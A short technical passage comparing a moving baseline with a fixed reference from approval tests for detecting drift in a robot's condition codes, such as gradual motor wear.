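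A moving baseline like Yang's is adequate for finding the moment of a change, but it would come to treat a shifted code as normal if the shift lasted long enough. An operator may also need to know whether the robot is still working under the conditions it was approved for, which requires a fixed reference, such as the codes recorded during the approval tests. Gradual motor wear could then trigger a warning once the total became large, even if no single month's wear was enough to raise an alarm.
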